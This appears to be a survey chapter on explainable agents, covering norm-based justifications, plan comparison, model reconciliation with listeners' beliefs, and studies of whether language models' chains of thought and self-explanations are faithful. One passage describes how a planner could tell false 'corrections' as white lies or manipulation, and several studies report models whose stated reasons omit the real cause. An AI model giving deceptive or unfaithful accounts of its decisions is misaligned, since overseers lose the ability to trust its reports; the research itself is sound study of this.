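A preference is enough to explain a choice of coffee, but people expect a fuller explanation when an action breaks a rule. Langley gives the example of a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit other cars. Afterwards, he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that reaching the hospital quickly mattered more than traffic laws or politeness.

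This explanation is almost entirely about norms, which are the laws, orders, customs and moral principles that a society expects its members to follow. Langley defines normative agency as following society's norms as far as possible. An agent has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

Langley hypothesizes that any system with both explainable agency and normative agency will also have justified agency, without additional machinery. The reasoning is that an agent can store norms in much the same form as goals. If it already records how its goals affected a decision, it will also record how its norms did, and can retrieve and report both in the same way.

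Langley stresses that this doesn't follow from the definitions and could turn out to be false. Norms may require richer explanations than goals do, or questions about them may require new kinds of answer. Langley proposes a test modelled on lesion studies, which compare how a system behaves with and without some of its parts. Researchers would separately extend an existing agent to explain its past actions and to let norms guide its behaviour. After showing that each extension works, they would combine the two and check whether the agent gives acceptable explanations in terms of norms. If it did not, they would look for what was missing. Langley suggests a simulated city with traffic signals and pedestrians as a setting, but reports no results.

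The drive to hospital suggests where the hypothesis might fail. An agent with both abilities could faithfully explain that it gave a life more weight than a red light. But a court might also ask whether that weight was right, and a record of how the norm affected the agent's decision may not contain any justification for the norm. Similarly, the delivery robot can report its damage penalties but not justify them.

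### A robot that refuses to shoplift

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, put Langley's definition into practice in a very simple world. A robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It could also walk out without paying. It has two rules, which the researchers wrote in temporal logic, a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually":

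1. For each object o: always ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
2. For each object o: eventually (leave ∧ holding(o))

The first rule forbids the robot to leave with anything it hasn't bought, and the second tells it to leave with everything. The cost of breaking a rule is the number of objects for which the robot breaks it. The first rule has a higher priority, so no amount of success with the second can make up for stealing even one object. (Rules of equal priority can be traded off according to their weights.)

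| What the robot could do | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave with both | 1 | 0 |

The robot buys the glasses and leaves. When someone asks it a "why" question, it first checks whether the question is based on a mistake. If asked why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. It then checks whether the alternative was possible. If asked why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.

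If there was an alternative, the robot works out a course of action that would have led to it, and compares the rules this would have broken with the rules it actually broke. When someone asks why it didn't leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. The person can then ask how it would have done so, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot explains that it would have bought the watch and taken the glasses without paying, which is worse than leaving without the watch.

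The robot's most revealing answer is about why it bought the glasses. It replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking any more important rule, and when questioned further, it describes buying the watch instead. Its rules gave it no reason to choose the glasses, and when two options are equally good, a faithful answer should show that. An agent that always had to give a reason might have claimed that the glasses were more useful.

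The method assumes that every action has a predictable result and that the robot always follows its rules as well as possible. It therefore never checks whether the alternative would have been better, and a robot using it could not admit a mistake. Kasenberg and colleagues also leave open how a robot should explain a bad outcome caused by chance.

The researchers tested the explanations on 89 people, who read short conversations with the robot. Some read full explanations, some read vague ones that mentioned more important rules without naming them, and others read explanations that quoted the logical formulas almost unchanged. People found the full explanations clearer than either alternative and felt that they understood the robot's decisions better. They also trusted a robot that gave full explanations more than one that quoted formulas. The paper concludes that full explanations also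 increased trust compared with vague ones, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Penalties in a nurses' schedule

Ranking rules by priority works when one rule should always take precedence, but a hospital that schedules nurses has to balance many smaller demands. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses penalties to balance such demands. Its scheduling agent runs on answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as logical rules and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them.

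The agent has 20 policies, which state what it must or must not do. One forbids it to understaff a shift, another requires each nurse's two weekly days off to be consecutive, and the other 18 express individual nurses' preferences. The agent can violate a policy, but each violation adds a penalty, and the solver looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. Understaffing adds five points plus one for each missing nurse, and every other violation adds three.

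To explain a decision, the program forbids it and solves the problem again. In one example, a user asks why a nurse named Zelda had 3 February 2024 off. The program adds a constraint that she must work that day and looks for a new schedule. The new schedule has a penalty of three points because it violates a policy that Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday. The program then explains that every possible schedule without this day off would violate the agent's policies, and cites the Saturday policy.

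This is close to what Kasenberg and colleagues do. Both systems construct an alternative and cite the rules it would break. The answer is reliable if the solver finds the best alternative schedule, but sometimes it doesn't. In a second example, the user asks why a nurse named Howard did not work the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no preferences on record, so the solver must search a vast number of schedules. If five seconds pass without a new schedule, the program stops waiting and uses the latest one. In that schedule, a nurse named Yanni works a night shift instead of the day shift she prefers, so the program cites Yanni's preference.

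The program adds a note that other schedules might violate different policies. But it still states that every schedule would violate some policy, which an unfinished search cannot establish. There might be a schedule that gives Howard the day shift and violates no policy. If so, the faithful answer would be that the choice was arbitrary, like the shopping robot's choice of the glasses. The program could avoid this problem by reporting only that it found no better schedule in the time available.

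Leaving a shift one nurse short adds six penalty points, while disappointing three nurses adds nine. If those were the only two options, the agent would leave the shift short because that option has the lower total. A manager who asked why would learn which policies the alternative violated, but she would also need the point values to understand the decision, and the reason for those values to judge it.

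Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine understood each one on first reading, but five wanted more information about Howard's schedule. One participant suggested replacing the note with all the reasons for the decision.

### Agents that do not decide this way

All these explanations are faithful only if the agent made its decision using the beliefs, goals and rules it cites. The shopping robot meets this condition because it works out what to do from the same two rules it quotes. A neural network trained to fetch coffee might behave exactly like Jo, and an engineer could draw a goal-plan tree that fits its behaviour. The algorithm would then produce the same six factors, but they would describe the engineer's tree and might be unrelated to how the network chose.

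Even a BDI agent can go wrong in this way. Winikoff's algorithm infers a preference whenever the agent passes over an available option. If the agent had picked at random, Jo would claim to prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee when he had no preference. The original version reduces this risk by labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance, and stating which matters most. Its answers are faithful if the agent uses the same labels to choose.

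*AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, addresses a related problem in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. Jason checks plans in the order the programmer wrote them and takes the first one whose condition holds. AgentSpeaX therefore cites the unmet conditions that ruled out earlier plans, and reports a preference only if it has separate information about one.

AgentSpeaX also takes its reasons from a time-stamped record of what the agent did, because a tree shows only what the agent could do. In one example, a cleaning robot moves from place to place and picks up any rubbish it finds. When asked why it picked something up at step 2, it answers that it believed there was no rubbish where it stood at step 1, but believed there was at step 2. Without the times, these two beliefs would contradict each other. The researchers translated the record of the robot's run into the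 explainer's format by hand.

The objection is largely correct for agents that don't store beliefs and goals, but it doesn't make the vocabulary useless. One response is to build agents that the vocabulary describes accurately. Gyevnar and colleagues see people's preference for explanations that cite purposes as an argument for vehicles that plan with explicit goals. Langley's view that opaque learned policies will not suffice has the same practical consequence.

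Another response is to treat a claim about a goal as a prediction. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a goal explains behaviour across a range of circumstances. A person who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. If the delivery robot's neural network takes the lake path to protect the glassware, then when that path is closed it should take another smooth route, provided one is open and quick enough. If it crosses the cobbles instead, the explanation is probably false. Taking the smooth route would support the explanation but not prove it, since the network might be avoiding cobbles for some other reason. Researchers can also infer an agent's intentions from many observed runs, but the runs show what the agent usually does and may not explain a particular decision.

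Agents that include a language model are harder to classify because their plans may be explicit while the process that writes them is opaque. Montese argues that explaining an agent by its purpose requires tracing a reliable causal path from inputs to outputs, which is difficult with language models because they learn to predict the next piece of text. Winikoff and colleagues warn that plans generated by a language model may be harder to trace because they lack a stable symbolic structure.

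Suppose a language model writes the delivery robot's plan for the morning and a BDI program carries it out. The program can faithfully explain that the robot turned left because the plan went round the lake, and that it adopted the plan because there were parcels to deliver. It cannot explain why the model chose that route. It could add that the robot wanted to protect the glassware, and the supervisor would probably believe it. Unless someone has evidence that the glassware influenced the model, the robot should answer questions about the choice of route only by saying that a language model wrote the plan.

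## Answers built by comparing plans and correcting the listener's beliefs

A robot that uses a planner to choose its route can run the planner again when someone questions the result. Researchers in automated planning use this in two ways. In one, the robot makes a new plan that follows the listener's alternative, then compares it with the original. In the other, called model reconciliation, the robot identifies the mistaken beliefs that led the listener to expect a different plan and corrects the fewest needed to explain its own.

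Both methods need a planning model, which describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action costs, requires and changes. Engineers write the model as separate statements, so a program can add or remove them one at a time.

Suppose the delivery robot carries a folder across the law faculty by route A, which takes nine minutes. The supervisor knows how long A takes, but she believes that route B takes five minutes and route C ten. She doesn't know that B would take 12 minutes, because a door is locked and the robot would have to fetch the porter, or that C would take 14, because the lift is slow.

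### Planning again with the listener's alternative

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) warn against answering "Why did you do that?" with "Because it got me closer to the goal", which is obvious. They propose following the original plan up to the point where the person would have acted differently, inserting the person's action and planning the rest from there. If the supervisor asks "Why not route B?", the planner makes a new plan that has to use B, and the robot can answer that B would take 12 minutes and A takes nine.

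The planner may follow the person's suggestion and then undo it. If the supervisor only asks why the robot didn't turn left at the first corridor, the lowest-cost new plan may be to turn left, turn round and take route A. Forbidding a return to the same spot doesn't fully solve this, because the new plan can rejoin the old one later. In that case, Fox and colleagues suggest comparing the costs of the stretches where the two plans differ.

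Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, developed the idea into a working system. To learn what people ask, they showed plans from three scenarios to 15 participants and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were "why" questions. In about 90% of the 168, participants asked for a particular decision to be contrasted with an alternative. They most often asked why an action was in the plan at all (75 questions).

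The system turns each question into a constraint φ and adds it to the planning model Π, so the planner itself needs no changes. Every plan for the new model, written Π × φ, is also valid for the original model and satisfies φ. To force an action into the plan, the system creates a new fact such as "has used route B", makes it an effect of that action and adds it to the goals. To forbid an action, the system creates a new fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it to be true at the end.

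In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry store pallets. Tom prepares a shelf about eight minutes into the plan, although Jerry doesn't need it until much later. A user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. In a new plan with this delay, Tom is still in the way when Jerry arrives with the pallet, and the job takes 7.5 minutes longer. The user can question the new plan too, adding further constraints until satisfied.

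In most of the tests, planning again didn't take much longer than planning the first time. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from standard planning benchmarks. The median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every benchmark problem, although one question added almost two minutes. The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 within the time allowed, usually three minutes. Questions that removed an action were the hardest, with 30 failures out of 120. When they added constraints one after another, the planner could still solve 20 of 30 problems after 12 questions. As with the nurses' schedule, a search that runs out of time doesn't show that no plan exists.

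Some constraints led to better plans. In one benchmark, adding the constraint from a randomly generated question cut the plan's duration from about 256 time units to 171, because the planner had not found the best plan the first time. The correct answer to "Why not B?" may therefore be that B would have been better, an answer the shopping robot described earlier could never give.

Twenty volunteers then used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the old and new plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them side by side without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. The study did not test whether either group understood the plan correctly. Some people in the first group still wanted the system to explain the logic behind each action.

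As with the service tunnel earlier, the comparison can be accurate without being faithful, because the planner may not have evaluated route B until the supervisor asked about it.

Recent work applies the method to harder planning problems. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web tool that answers contrastive questions in hybrid domains, where some quantities, such as a battery's charge, change continuously while others change in steps.

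### The fewest corrections that make the plan best

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) says a person may not accept a good plan because they can't work through as many possibilities as the planner or because they have different beliefs about the task. Comparing plans can help in both cases, but it doesn't identify the mistaken belief. The new plan for route B would include fetching the porter, but the supervisor might not notice that step in a plan with hundreds of them.

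Model reconciliation looks for the mistaken belief directly. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it using two planning models, the robot's model Mᴿ and the listener's model Mᴴ. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan π\* is the cheapest in its own model, but not in the listener's:

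C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ), but C(π\*, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ)

An explanation is a set of corrections, each of which makes one statement in the listener's model agree with the robot's. If M′ is the listener's model after the corrections, the explanation must reduce the gap between the robot's plan and the cheapest one:

C(π\*, M′) − C\*(M′) < C(π\*, Mᴴ) − C\*(Mᴴ)

The explanation is complete if the gap falls to zero, so that the listener also finds no better plan than the robot's. A minimally complete explanation does this with the fewest corrections.

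| Route | Robot's model | Supervisor's beliefs | After hearing about the door | After hearing about the lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| C | 14 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Cheapest | A | B | A | B |

At first the gap is 9 − 5 = 4. Mentioning only the lift leaves it at 4, because route B still looks best. Mentioning only the door reduces it to zero, so the minimal explanation is "The door on route B is locked."

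The search for this explanation starts from the listener's model. It tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, and stops at the first set that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model. Because it tries smaller sets first, no complete explanation can be shorter. Among sets of equal size, it first tries corrections that affect the robot's plan or the plan the listener expects. The supervisor expects route B, so the search tries the door before the lift.

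A simpler method is for the robot to report every difference between the models, here both the door and the lift. Another is to report only the differences that concern actions in its own plan, but then it would tell the supervisor nothing, because she is already right about route A.

The search can be slow because it has to check whether each set of corrections makes the robot's plan optimal. In tests by Chakraborti and colleagues on four block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, and 48 seconds to nearly two hours when they differed in ten. A faster approximate check sometimes stopped too early, giving three corrections in two delivery problems that needed five. Minimal explanations aren't always much shorter than the full list of corrections. In four problems about planetary rovers, one or two corrections out of ten were enough, but the delivery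 problems needed four or five out of five.

A minimal explanation can also stop making sense of a plan when the listener learns something else. In the 2017 paper's example, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this expects Fetch to pick up a block and drive off, and wonders why it tucks its arm before driving. The minimal explanation is that it can't move until its arm is tucked. If the user later learns that the torso must be low too, the plan seems to be missing a step to lower it, because the user doesn't know that tucking the arm does this.

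A monotonic explanation remains complete whatever else the listener learns about the robot's model. For the Fetch robot, the shortest monotonic explanation has two corrections: moving requires a low torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso.

### The human study

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, presented at a 2019 conference on human-robot interaction. In their scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on a map made before the disaster. Since then, rubble has closed some paths, and others have opened.

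In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot, and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to show that each plan would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations.

Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of alternatives, in effect combining model reconciliation with plan comparison.

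In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. For each of 12 maps, the robot showed them a route, and they had to judge whether it was the best route or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also pass, or give up five points for an explanation. The software chose at random among a minimal explanation, a full list of differences, and a list of only those differences that concerned actions in the plan.

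People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, whichever type of explanation they received. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. However, the paper reports accuracy only for people who asked for one, so it is unclear how much the explanations improved their judgements. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but all its plans worked, so the study did not test whether they would distrust a bad one.

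Sometimes the robot's route was already the best one on the participant's own map. People asked for explanations less often in these cases, but still did so about a third of the time. The proportion is approximate, because the paper reports 447 cases, although 27 people with 12 maps each should have produced 324. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route. This is a problem for the theory, which assumes that listeners can find the best plan in their own model. Someone who can't may need help comparing plans even after the robot has corrected every mistaken belief.

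### Choosing a plan that needs no explanation

The robot can also avoid the question by doing what the listener expects. In *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration* (Kambhampati, 2019), a plan is explicable if it is close to what the person would expect from their own model of the robot. Route B is explicable to the supervisor, so if the robot takes it, she has no reason to ask about the choice. But the folder will arrive three minutes later than by route A. She may also ask why a five-minute journey took 12 minutes, and the robot would then have to explain after all.

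A robot can compromise by choosing a plan with a somewhat higher cost that needs a shorter explanation. In the human study, the robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. The compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and the fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. These figures would depend on how far the two maps differed.

Explicable behaviour is easy to confuse with legible behaviour, which helps an observer work out what the robot is trying to do. For example, a robot heading for the left of two adjacent doors might swing wide to the left early on. This path is longer and may look odd, but it shows people sooner which door the robot is heading for. Behaviour is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal can anticipate the robot's next actions. *Explicability?* (2019), which proposes a taxonomy, describes the meanings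 researchers have given these words as overlapping and sometimes conflicting.

Legible behaviour can prevent some questions about an agent's goal, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose that goal. A passer-by may see at once that a robot is heading for the left-hand door without knowing why it has to go there.

### Estimating what the listener believes

Route B is explicable only if the robot is right about what the supervisor believes, and the robot needs the same knowledge to choose its corrections. The 2017 paper assumed that the robot had the listener's model. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) warns that this assumption can lead to incorrect conclusions about the listener and worse explanations.

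Kambhampati suggests several ways to obtain the listener's model. If the robot and the person started with the same map, the robot can assume that the person still relies on it. It can also learn from past interactions, or prepare for several possible sets of beliefs at once. For example, the robot may not know whether the supervisor thinks route C takes ten minutes or eight. If she thinks it takes eight, C will look better than A once she hears about the door. Mentioning both the door and the lift would work in either case, but make the answer longer.

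The question is also evidence of what the supervisor believes. If she asks "Why not B?", she probably believes that B takes less than nine minutes, so she may not know about the door.

Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem because their system needs only the alternative the listener wants to test, not her beliefs. They also object that model reconciliation relies on optimal plans, because finding the best plan is often impractical, and no general procedure is guaranteed to find it for problems with numerical quantities. A person may also judge plans by different standards from the planner. If the supervisor cares more about noise than time, correcting her beliefs about the door won't persuade her that A is best.

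The robot may instead be the one that is wrong. If the porter unlocked the door an hour ago, B really does take five minutes. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, therefore do not assume that either side's beliefs are correct. They aim to reduce the difference between what each side expects the other to do and what the other plans to do. When the robot notices a mismatch or the person interrupts, a language model identifies which side lacks a fact. The researchers propose to test this with a person and a robot preparing a dinner party, but report no results.

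Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system of this kind for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. It has no stored model of the user's beliefs. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records for the cause:

1. It checks whether the robot knows that type of object.
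2. It checks whether the robot can in fact perform the action, in which case the user is mistaken.
3. It checks whether the robot has detected the object in the room.
4. It looks for an unmet condition that blocks the action. If there isn't one, the robot has not learned to perform it.

The user can dispute the explanation. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes the robot's record. This is useful when the user can see the drawer better than the robot. But if the user is wrong, the robot will act on the user's mistake. The system also answers a narrower question than the 2017 method, because it looks for what prevents an action and doesn't compare the costs of plans.

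### True answers that mislead

After the supervisor learns about the door, she still believes that route C takes ten minutes. If cleaners close route A the next day, she will send the robot by C, expecting it to be two minutes faster than B. In fact, C takes 14 minutes and B takes 12. The explanation was true and complete by the formal definition, but it left her with a mistaken belief that would lead her to choose the slower route.

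Requiring a monotonic explanation would not have prevented this, because the explanation that mentions only the door is already monotonic. Learning about the lift later only makes A look better. Monotonicity ensures that she will keep agreeing with one plan, but not that she can choose well among the others. If she will have to plan routes herself, the robot should mention the lift as well. She could also ask "Why not C?", and planning again with C imposed would show that it takes 14 minutes, but she has no particular reason to ask.

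A robot could also deceive her deliberately. In the 2017 method, every correction must agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, the planner could give explanations that contradict its model. For example, it could falsely tell the supervisor that route B is flooded, which would make route A look best as effectively as the locked door. Kambhampati acknowledges that the method could be used for white lies and manipulation. An auditor could detect such a lie by checking each correction against the robot's stored planning model, but the supervisor could not from the answer alone.

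### Putting plans into the listener's words

Even a truthful answer is useless if the supervisor doesn't understand the planner's terms, and the planner can't process a question that uses terms missing from its model. Krarup and colleagues assume that the person and the planner share names for actions, objects and facts. A user of their warehouse system might want to know why a pallet took so long to arrive, but the planning model has no term for the time between two actions. The user could ask indirectly by adding constraints that bring the two actions closer together, though this takes some skill.

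Language models can bridge some of these gaps by matching the user's words to the system's, but they can't supply knowledge that the planning model lacks. In the wheelchair system, a user may ask about a "greenish cup" that the robot's records list as "green_mug", and the language model matches the two descriptions. If the user asks about a pineapple and the robot has no such category, the system can only explain that it doesn't know the object.

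In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested language models that translate between people and a planning program. One model turns the person's question into a formal query, the planning program computes the answer, and another model puts the answer into ordinary words. A third suggests questions, because people in a pilot study often struggled to think of any.

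The formal answers concern conflicts between goals. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that can't all be achieved together, but dropping any one makes the rest achievable. For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the program identifies the match as the goal to give up. The language model might then reply, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

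In the main study, 131 people planned a harder version of this afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. They had 15 minutes to find the combination of goals worth the most points. Sixty-six of them, the language-model group, could type their own questions or choose from suggestions. The other 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates. The language-model group found the explanations more helpful, but its average score of 20.8 points was not statistically significantly higher than the template group's 20.5. Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. This may mean that the answers helped, or that people who tried harder both asked more and scored better.

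Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors led it to ask for unnecessary clarification or to treat a new question as a follow-up that needed no new calculation. The researchers did not measure whether the final wording matched the planner's answer. Suppose the planner finds only that dinner conflicts with the match, and the language model adds that the match is likely to finish late. The parent can't tell that the planner never calculated this. Showing the planner's formal result in simple template wording beside the language model's sentence would let the parent see which part came from the planner.

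## Asking a language model why it acted

Suppose a language model now chooses the delivery robot's route, and the supervisor asks it why the robot went round the lake. Unlike a planner, a language model accepts any question in ordinary words, answers fluently and can take follow-up questions. However, nothing in its design ensures that the answer reflects what produced the action. The model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, by predicting words that fit what came before. A sentence about cobbles and glassware would fit here whether or not the glassware affected the choice. Claude's false account of how it added two numbers arose in a similar way.

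People may treat three kinds of text from a language model as an explanation. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before it acts. This reasoning can influence the action because the model's later words depend partly on its earlier ones. A self-explanation is the model's account of why it gave an answer or took an action, and people usually ask for it afterwards. A confession is a report that developers have specifically trained the model to give about its own conduct, such as whether it broke an instruction.

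### Reasoning written before the action

The robot's model might write "the load includes glassware, so I will avoid the cobbles" and then pick the lake path. That text can serve as a decision trace only if the choice followed from it.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this on language models playing poker. Before each move, the model wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule for comparing the two, and its decision. The moves almost always matched the stated decisions, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner in the runs that measured this.

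The decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Its own rule was to raise when the first figure exceeded the second by more than five points, but it only matched the bet, because the hand had "marginal strength". A third of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could classify were of this kind, and 99.5% of those were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, such errors fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

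Anyone who read only Haiku's figures and rule would have predicted the wrong move. The remark about marginal strength may have been the real reason, but the test can't establish that, because it checks only whether the parts of the text agree with each other and with the move. A model could also write reasoning that leads to a decision it would have made anyway.

To find out what caused a model's choice, researchers have to change the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?* with a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its chain of thought gave the reason that the show "was a big hit". When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The model's stated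 reason left out the show's position, much as the shoppers' reasons did in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. The researchers selected this single example, so it doesn't show how often chains of thought leave out the main cause.

Bad reasoning can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot that answers one question, because an agent may store its reasoning and build on it later. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, describe a system that checks each reasoning step for faults such as contradictions and missing assumptions, and repairs them before the agent acts or updates its memory. They call reasoning faithful if the available evidence supports every step, but reasoning that meets this standard may not be what produced the decision. The robot could give a well-supported argument for the lake path even if it chose that path because of a badly flawed one.

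### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Zerilli proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets people predict what a system will do with other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement:

1. A language model answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. (In some cases it gives the explanation first.)
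2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Five other language models predict how the first model will answer the similar case, once without seeing its explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

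NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose explanations raise prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80. The gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. An NSG of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they made predictions worse. Dividing by the largest possible gain adjusts for high starting accuracy, since predictors who are already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points.

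Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, which covered health, business, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped overall, with an NSG ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for one of the Gemma 3 models. GPT-5.2 was close to the worked example, with accuracy rising from 72.5% to 82.1%. Very small models gave poor explanations, but beyond a modest size, neither a larger model nor more reasoning clearly helped. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

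The NSG varied widely by topic. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors read it and then wrongly predict the model's answer in the similar case. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and roughly 7% for the leading models. In one case, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. That principle applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain why the answers differed. The difference apparently came from the pedestrians' gender,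 which the explanation didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so no explanation could make their answers fully predictable. The researchers estimated this limit for two models by asking the questions repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would have given an NSG of 78%. With the model's explanations, the NSG was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

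### Whether models know something about themselves that others don't

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is a sensible argument for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference in points |
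|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer can't. Some of the advantage may come from models having access to their own hidden reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models don't reason this way and still had a small advantage.

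The table also shows that explanations from a substitute model, which had no special information about the original, produced about nine-tenths of the gain. This may be partly because the predictors were biased towards predicting that answers would change. Without an explanation, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With an explanation, it did so in 18%. Almost any reasonable explanation might have produced some of this reduction. The difference of a few points between a model's own explanations and the substitute's is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than the headline gains of 11 to 37%.

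The leading models in this study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, now have successors. Karvonen and colleagues published a more recent measurement in August 2026, with a much less favourable result. It tested the explanations of only two models, the open Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, also open, so it doesn't show whether the successors explain themselves better.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers it would produce. A second language model investigated by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses to each version. Gemma made the mistake in 26 responses to the original prompt but in only one when the second model renamed the function's inputs a and b, so the names "max" and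 "min" had caused the mistake.

Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and the experiments had already shown whether each claim was true. The researchers asked the two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models to help them judge the claims. None of the five judged the claims better with the explanations than with the conversation transcript alone.

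Karvonen's result probably differs from Mayne's in large part because the material was different. A patient description lists only a few features, so a good explanation can name the decisive one. Karvonen's transcripts were often long and contained many possible causes of the behaviour, which the researchers had chosen because it was surprising. A supervisor is also more likely to ask about an action that surprised her, so Karvonen's less favourable result may be closer to her situation.

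The researchers found no privileged self-knowledge either. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. Both times, the other model did as well as the one predicting itself. Mayne instead tested explanations as the models normally give them. Other researchers did find an advantage for the same two models in a narrower experiment, so the question is still open.

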